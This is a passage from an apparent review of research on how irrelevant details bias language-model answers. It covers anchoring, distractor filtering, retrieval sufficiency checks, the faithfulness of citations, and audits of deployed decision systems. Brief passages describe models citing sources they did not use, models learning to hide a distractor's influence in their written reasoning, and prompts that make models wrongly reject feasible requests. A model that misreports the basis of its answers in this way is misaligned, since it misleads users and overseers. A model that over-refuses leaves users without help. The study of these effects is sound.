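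Voting across repeated runs helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. Suppose an irrelevant detail, the sister's loan, makes a model give the wrong date in 20% of runs and the right one in the rest. The majority of 21 runs would be wrong about once in a thousand times. If the detail misled the model in 60% of runs, the majority would be wrong about 83% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

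With the best method, at least one of the 20 runs was correct for 99.7% of the arithmetic problems. Repeated runs help less with errors about unstated requirements. Li and colleagues ran each of the 400 CORE-100 prompts seven times, and Claude Opus 4.6 got all seven right on 95% of them. On the remaining prompts it was nearly always wrong, and it never got exactly five or six right, so voting could hardly have changed its score.

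Kraishan tested a simpler remedy, adding one line to the anchoring scenarios that told the model to repeat every number in the prompt, including the anchor, before answering. The anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, by 0.004 to 0.036. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect of 0.163.

The result just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .057). Kraishan also reports a simpler test that counts only the direction of each change (p = .063). All five scenarios improved, which gives the lowest p-value this test can produce with five scenarios, so it could not have reached significance. Anchoring fell in five of the seven models and rose in DeepSeek-V3.

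The comparison is also weak because Kraishan added the line only to prompts with an anchor, then compared the answers with those from control prompts that had neither. If restating numbers shifts answers for some other reason, the shift would look like a change in anchoring. Running the control prompts with the line as well would settle this. The result is still mildly relevant to whether a number's mere presence causes anchoring. Restating a number puts it in the text a second time, so if repetition alone drove anchoring, the effect should have grown.

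### Asking for several estimates

Someone who has to produce five estimates might consider values further from the anchor. Jhang tested this idea in November 2026:

1. The model gives five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it thinks that estimate is.
2. The weights should add up to one, and the software rescales them if they don't.
3. The software multiplies each estimate by its weight and adds the results.

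In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol read about Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and judged how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its weighted estimate was

0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%.

Asked directly in a separate run, it said 2%.

With random anchors, the method reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B, whose anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but increased it in gpt-oss-120b, whose index rose from 0.039 to 0.197. The gap between gpt-oss-120b's estimates after high and low anchors grew from about 3% to about 17%. These comparisons are descriptive because neither change was among the planned formal tests. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a planned test found no reliable change.

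Jhang also tested the method on prompts where the detail deserved weight. In one experiment, the prompt said that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should be close to 100%. Asking for several estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. In another, an independent adviser recommended one of two options, and the method reduced the influence of this useful advice on gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the method can weaken the effect of good evidence as well as bad, it may reduce bias scores without improving judgment.

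Average error also rose slightly on probability problems that models could already solve, by about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B. Later experiments traced the harm to the request for weights, which raised three kinds of error by 2 to 4 points. Using the weights to average estimates the model had already given changed those errors by less than 0.1 points. In a pilot with only four story problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points when it answered directly, 19.3 with five estimates, and 7.3 when it had to commit to one estimate before listing five others.

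Jhang also replaced the usual 0–100 scale with smaller ones, such as 0 to 13. The models repeated numbers from the prompt much less often, but their errors grew. Copying a number and misjudging a probability are evidently different problems, and a remedy for one can worsen the other.

### Rewriting or filtering what the model reads

Another approach removes the irrelevant detail before the model answers. In *System 2 Attention* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023), the best-known early version, the model first rewrites the prompt, keeping only the relevant parts and leaving out opinions that could sway it. It then answers from the rewritten prompt alone. This raised Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy on GSM-IC problems with on-topic distractors from 51.7% to 61.3%.

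Rewriting the prompt ensures that the model doesn't see a deleted detail when it answers, so the detail's presence can't influence the answer. No instruction can ensure this. But the same model decides what to delete, so it can keep a misleading detail or delete one it needs and can't recover when it answers. Rewriting also at least doubles the number of calls to the model.

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter for retrieved passages. A separate model checked whether a passage supported the answer, and if it did not, the system fell back on an answer produced without retrieval. The filter prevented irrelevant passages from lowering performance, but it also threw out some relevant ones.

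Iratni and colleagues had the same difficulty in December 2025. They trained a small classifier to predict from a question's wording how many facts it requires, then retrieved exactly that number of passages. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four facts, this method missed needed passages and did worse than always retrieving five. Retrieving the true number of passages also did worse than always retrieving five.

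Their improved version has four steps:

1. The classifier predicts the number of passages, k.
2. The search retrieves a larger, fixed set.
3. A language model reads the question and that set, and picks the k most relevant passages.
4. The answering model sees only those.

With the strongest search method, filtering the passages raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17.7% to 19.9% on MuSiQue and from 48.8% to 52.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Putting the most relevant passages last added a fraction of a point. When the selecting model also chose how many passages to keep, the MuSiQue score was 17.1%, slightly below the result without filtering, so deciding how many passages to discard seems harder than deciding which to discard first.

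A November 2026 study, *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared simple and more elaborate ways of filtering retrieved documents. In the simplest, a language model rates each document's relevance to the question from 0 to 5, the software keeps the highest-rated ones, and the same model answers from them. For ten documents, this takes 11 model calls instead of one. Averaged over five open models, this filter reliably improved accuracy on all three main sets of questions. Rating every document three times, or adding ratings for consistency and conflict, took two to three times as many assessment calls and did not reliably improve accuracy further. Voting over three answers from the unfiltered documents did not help either.

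The gain depended on how many documents the answering model was given. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions whose web search results contradict each other.

| Documents in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +7.6 | +11.4 |
| 5 | −2.1 | +6.8 |
| 10 | +1.3 | +2.1 |

With room for ten documents, nearly all of them fitted, so the filter could do little except change their order. When only three fit, replacing a useless document with a useful one gives the model evidence it would otherwise lack, so accuracy would rise even if distractors did no harm. It is therefore hard to tell from these results whether the filter remedies salience bias. A cleaner test would keep the useful documents the same and remove only the others.

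The filter also worked poorly against the most harmful kind of passage. In a test with Mistral-7B, half of the documents were either passages from other questions or passages that a language model had written to support a plausible wrong answer. Filtering raised accuracy from 71.4% to 78.2% with the unrelated passages and from 41.6% to 47.8% with the passages supporting wrong answers, which left accuracy about 30 points lower with the latter. A relevance rating is a poor defence against these passages because they are about the question.

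### Training on prompts with distractors

Yoran and colleagues' other method trains the answering model itself. They paired training questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages and trained the model to give the correct answer in either case, so it could not succeed by always trusting the passage or always ignoring it. As few as 1,000 examples made the model robust to irrelevant passages, and it still performed well with relevant ones. The models were from 2023, but the method is one of the few that trains a model both to use relevant passages and to ignore irrelevant ones.

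*Lost in the Noise* changes the reward used in training. The model attempts prompts that contain distractors, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn a high reward more likely. Lee and colleagues report that prompting, ordinary training on example answers, and rewarding only correct answers all failed to make models robust, but that also rewarding models for finding the useful information worked better. A reward for correctness alone can reinforce reasoning that used a distractor and reached the right answer by luck. However, the extra reward depends on the written reasoning, so a model could learn to stop mentioning a distractor that still influences its answer. Accuracy is therefore the safer measure of success.

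### Scoring remedies on paired prompts

Li and colleagues have made the strongest case against judging remedies by half of the evidence. Suppose a prompt makes a model say "drive" more often in every question about walking or driving. It will get more car wash questions right, and it will also tell more people to drive to the car wash for a gift card. They therefore score a remedy by the change in selectivity, which compares how often the model picks the demanded action with and without the requirement:

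ΔS = ΔpA − ΔpR

A prompt that raises both rates equally gains nothing.

Li and colleagues tried four prompts on the minimal pairs of CORE-100. In the first, they told the model to think step by step. In the second, they asked it to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and in the third, to break the goal into steps or resources. In the fourth, they asked it to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. They left the fourth prompt out of the 12 planned comparisons because it nearly reveals what the test measures. The table shows the change in selectivity.

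| Model | Step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Only one of the 12 planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement. DeepSeek R1, which was already among the most selective models, improved by 0.041 when it broke down the goal.

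A test limited to cases where the requirement applied would have missed the last prompt's effect on R1. In those cases, R1 picked the right action about as often as before (a change of −0.003). When the requirement did not apply, R1 acted on it anyway in 43% of answers, up from 12%. The prompt had introduced a new salient detail, because R1 imagined that something was unavailable and then seems to have answered as if that were true.

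These results don't rule out prompting as a remedy. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt, on four models that are now well behind the best. Claude Opus 4.6 already recognised every requirement that applied, so it had no room to improve in that respect. The main error on CORE-100 was acting on requirements that were absent, yet most of these prompts encourage a model to look for more requirements. A prompt that asked whether each requirement applies in the given case would be better suited to correcting that error.

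On HOB, the earlier and looser test, asking Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. The gain came entirely from prompts where the requirement was absent, on which the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On prompts where the requirement applied, where the remedy was meant to help, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

But the same figures look less bad by the paired standard. Llama 4 Scout's average of the two shares rose from 47.7% to 57.6%, because it had so often acted on absent requirements before. GPT-5.4 improved by more than 10 points on both kinds of prompt. These gains would make listing conditions a useful remedy for both models if HOB were a good paired test, but its rewrites change many words at once and its automatic grader is less reliable when the requirement is absent. GPT-5.4 got slightly worse on CORE-100,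 which is more trustworthy because its pairs are cleaner. The two tests also differ in format and scoring, so nobody knows exactly why their results disagree.

### Other remedies by the same standard

The SaliTrap prefixes have not faced an equal test, because SaliTrap has no feasible tasks. Wu and colleagues do point out that an average gain can hide losses. If R is the share of items that a prefix rescues and Q is the share that the model had right but now gets wrong, then

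gain = R − Q.

This compares two prompts on the same impossible task, however, so even a Q of zero would not show what happens to feasible tasks.

False rejections matter because most requests are feasible. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are impossible. A prefix that raises avoidance by 30 points would catch 30 more of them. If it also made the model wrongly reject 2% of the 9,900 feasible requests, 198 users would get a useless answer. Counting each error equally, the prefix would do more harm than good if it wrongly rejected more than about 0.3% of feasible requests. The 1% share of impossible requests is invented and may be too low or too high, but we can't tell from the published gains whether the prefix helps overall without also knowing how many feasible requests it wrongly rejects.

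Restating the anchor has not been tested with informative numbers. All of Kraishan's anchors are meant to be irrelevant, so a model that ignored all numbers would look ideal. A fuller test would include a number that should still move the estimate, such as a reliable valuation. Jhang ran comparisons of this kind, which revealed the harm to gpt-oss-120b.

Tests of filters and mixed training are fairer, because the answer usually depends on some of the passages. A filter that discarded every passage, or a model that ignored them all, would lose the evidence and score badly. The tests still leave out prompts where every passage is useful and removing any of them does harm.

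GSM-IC offers similar but weaker protection. A model that ignored too much would miss sentences needed for the calculation, and voting also did well on the clean problems. But the added sentence is always irrelevant, so a model could succeed by ignoring whichever sentence looks out of place. A stronger test would sometimes make the added sentence relevant. In the library prompt, for example, the sentence about the sister could become "Priya's card limits each loan to 10 days." The book would then be due on 13 March, and a model that still answered 24 March would have learned to skip the added sentence without judging whether it mattered.

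## What this means for decision support built on supplied records

Systems that help people make decisions often work from records, such as a patient's file, a tenant's emails or a company's policies. Developers usually tell the model to base its answer on this material, a practice called grounding. Grounding makes the model less likely to invent facts or rely on outdated training data. But the instruction also implies that the material is worth using, so the model may give weight to details that are in the file only because a database prints every field.

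*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested the effect of one such instruction. Each of 30 cases had a three-part question and reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. For example, a student asked whether an overseas degree qualified for a course, what English score it required and whether an average of 70% was enough. Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 90%. Telling the models to answer only from the material, and to say when it did not cover something, cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

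The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. If the source stated that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a model might answer that 6.5 is required, which gives a relevant detail more weight than the source does. A student with a 6.0 could then give up on a programme that would have accepted them. With the instruction in place, the stricter of two automatic judges found an added or overstated claim in 17% of the covered parts for Haiku and 19% for Llama.

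### When documents make answers worse

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found that a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, answered more accurately without retrieved documents than with them. With retrieval, the model received three passages and instructions to answer only from them, or to reply "Not enough information" if they fell short. Fasolino ran each of the 49 questions, 12 of which were repeats, three times, for 147 runs per condition.

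| What the model received | Correct (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieved passages | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| No passages | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| True but off-topic passages | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The six-point gap between the first two rows amounts to nine runs and came from questions where the search missed the answer. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages, but said it lacked information when given passages.

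The instructions also differed, because Fasolino had to tell the model to use its own knowledge when it had no passages. That permission may explain some or all of the gap. A fairer comparison would add a condition with retrieved passages and the same permission. The questions were also about well-known subjects, whereas a model is unlikely to have memorised a particular company's leave policy.

When the passages were off-topic, the model gave no correct answers in 147 runs, but it followed the prompt's instructions. Whether that is desirable depends on the question. If a patient's file does not give the current dose of a drug, "Not enough information" is the right answer, and a typical dose recalled from training could be dangerous. For a question about a football team, the same reply is just unhelpful. This behavior isn't salience bias, because the model gave the irrelevant details no weight.

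In Fasolino's main experiment, a program made passages false by swapping names or numbers, or by inserting a negation. Among questions the model had answered correctly from clean passages, it failed 35.7% when one passage was false, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Many of these failures were refusals. But 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false name or number also declined to commit, so a user could read the false detail even in a refusal.

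### Checking whether the material is enough

Before the model answers, a separate check can test whether the supplied text contains enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples.

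Merely supplying retrieved text seems to make models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval but only 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that change is desirable, since the text often contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the text did not contain it.

Refusing to answer whenever the supplied text is insufficient would be too strict, because models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check for sufficient text with the model's own confidence. The largest gain in accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer was between 2% and 10%, depending on the model.

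More recent work suggests that insufficient text is hardest to recognise when it looks relevant. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the unanswerable questions, while Fasolino's model answered none. This is probably largely because Fasolino's passages were off topic, while many of Chen and colleagues' named the right people and places but lacked a necessary fact. *CLADE* (2026) reports that accurate passages that are too general to settle the question can also stop a model from abstaining.

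Chen and colleagues built a small program, RINSE, that scores the passages before the main model receives them. It checks whether they cover each part of the question, whether any of them contains an answer, and whether together they are sufficient. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set, it scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time. GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4%, but it could only output yes or no, and each tie counted as half a success.

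Using RINSE to block questions had a cost. Averaged over the 12 models, it reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but also reduced the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. If f is the share of questions with insufficient passages, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the program helps only when

0.125 × f > 0.078 × (1 − f),

which means that f has to be above about 38%. Where a wrong answer is much worse than a refusal, the threshold is lower.

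Most sufficiency checks detect missing information but not surplus information, so a file that contains everything needed for a decision can pass even if it also contains twenty irrelevant entries. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) comes closer to solving this by linking each fact the question requires to a passage that states it, and keeping a set of passages in which every one is needed to cover those facts. That would exclude irrelevant entries, but only if the system correctly lists the required facts. This is difficult in medicine, where findings that seem unrelated can be relevant, as swollen joints can be when a patient has a bleeding tooth socket.

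### The limits of citations

Many systems cite a source for each statement so that users can check it. A citation can lead users to a supporting passage, but it does not prove that the model used that passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from memory and then attach a plausible source. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimate that, on questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven is unfaithful in this way. Training models to give correct answers did not reduce the rate.

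A faithful citation doesn't show that the source deserved any weight. Suppose a part-time employee asks about parental leave, and the assistant gives the full-time entitlement with a link to the full-time policy. The link is accurate and the model did rely on it, but the answer is wrong for this employee. Citations also leave out details that influence an answer without being stated in it. If a normal blood test makes a triage system less cautious, the answer may not mention the test.

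### An audit for a deployed system

An organisation can check for these influences by running the counterfactual test on its own cases:

1. Take a sample of real requests, and have someone who knows the field choose a detail for each that should not affect the decision.
2. Run every original prompt twice, with no change between runs.
3. Run it again with the irrelevant detail added, or removed if it was already there.
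4. Count how often the decision differs between the two identical runs, and how often it differs between the first run and the edited one.
5. Repeat the test with a detail that should change the decision.

Suppose a housing association uses a model to sort 200 repair requests into urgent and routine. (The numbers are invented.) When the association runs the same prompts again, 6 decisions change. When it adds to each prompt that a neighbour got a new boiler last year, 14 change, which is 8 more, or 4 percentage points. Nobody can tell which 8 they are, because some of the 14 would probably have changed anyway.

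With only 200 requests, this estimate is quite uncertain. If no request changed in both comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points either way, so the true excess could be zero or as high as 8 points. In that case, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur by chance about 12% of the time. If all 6 requests that changed on repetition also changed with the added detail, the remaining split is 8 to 0, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The association therefore has to record both results for each request, not just the totals. With 2,000 requests and the same rates, the margin would be at most about 1.4 points.

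A test should also record whether each changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Random variation should produce about as many changes in each direction. When Fasolino repeated identical prompts, the wording matched exactly only 88.4% of the time, but the number of correct answers hardly changed (115 and 114 out of 147). In an earlier version of the experiment, the supposedly unaltered condition turned 14 correct answers wrong and only one wrong answer right. A reviewer suspected an error, and Fasolino found that a bug had put a false passage into that condition.

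The software should log every edit and confirm that prompts meant to be identical are identical. It should also run all versions on the same day in mixed order, because Mohammadi found that results could shift between days even with the model's randomness setting at zero. For one case, nine out of ten runs agreed, but three more runs six days later all gave the opposite answer.

Decisions from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "routine", are easy to compare. Longer answers need a judge, and the choice of judge can affect the result. In Mohammadi's pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B under one judge model, but the difference disappeared under another. People should at least grade a sample of the answers themselves before seeing the judge's verdicts.

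Testing a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about when the windows were last cleaned, would help explain any excess. If it changes as many decisions as the sentence about the neighbour's boiler, the problem may be added text of any kind. If only the boiler sentence changes decisions, a detail probably has to look relevant to affect them.

The last step of the audit checks whether a remedy makes the model ignore details that matter. Suppose the association adds a smell of gas to 200 routine requests, and the model changes 180 of them to urgent. A new filter reduces the number of unjustified changes caused by mentioning the neighbour's boiler from 8 to 1, but the model now changes only 160 of the gas requests to urgent. The filter has prevented 7 unjustified changes but caused the model to miss 20 more emergencies.

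### Effects on the person who decides

The model's output often goes to a person who makes the final decision and may read only a summary of the record. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues studied summaries of product reviews and news interviews. On average, 26.42% of summaries changed the text's overall tone, for example from neutral to positive. In 10.12%, the summary was noticeably closer in meaning to the first third of the text than to the middle third.

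Not all of these changes are mistakes. One reviewer of the study objected that summarising always involves choosing what to emphasise, and that the study did not compare the summaries with ones written by people. The measure of tone is also imprecise. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of reviews. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, the two labels would disagree about 15% of the time even if no summary changed the tone. The errors are probably not independent, so the rate of false disagreement should be lower, but some of the reported changes may still be labelling errors.

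UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews or model summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, although the university describes it as "32% more likely". Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

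Alessa and colleagues deliberately chose cases where the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, so this is not the effect of a typical summary. In the first version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, only about 4% of review summaries changed in that direction. A change from positive to neutral was more common, and might well discourage buyers. The models were GPT-3.5 and several small open ones, all far behind current systems. The experiment is better evidence that readers act on a summary's tone than it is of how often summaries mislead them.

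This evidence also does not show that salience bias caused the changes in tone, because nobody added or removed a detail in the reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much influence, because the software looks for common themes and fake reviews tend to resemble each other. A point could then gain weight through repetition, even though the reviews that repeat it are unreliable.

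The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) found that AI advice could also reduce people's bias, but the effect depended on the bias and on how the advice was presented. In its experiment, 3,793 adults faced scenarios designed to trigger anchoring and three other biases. To measure the effect on its own staff, an organisation could extend the audit to them. It could randomly assign staff to read output from a prompt with or without the irrelevant detail, then compare their decisions.
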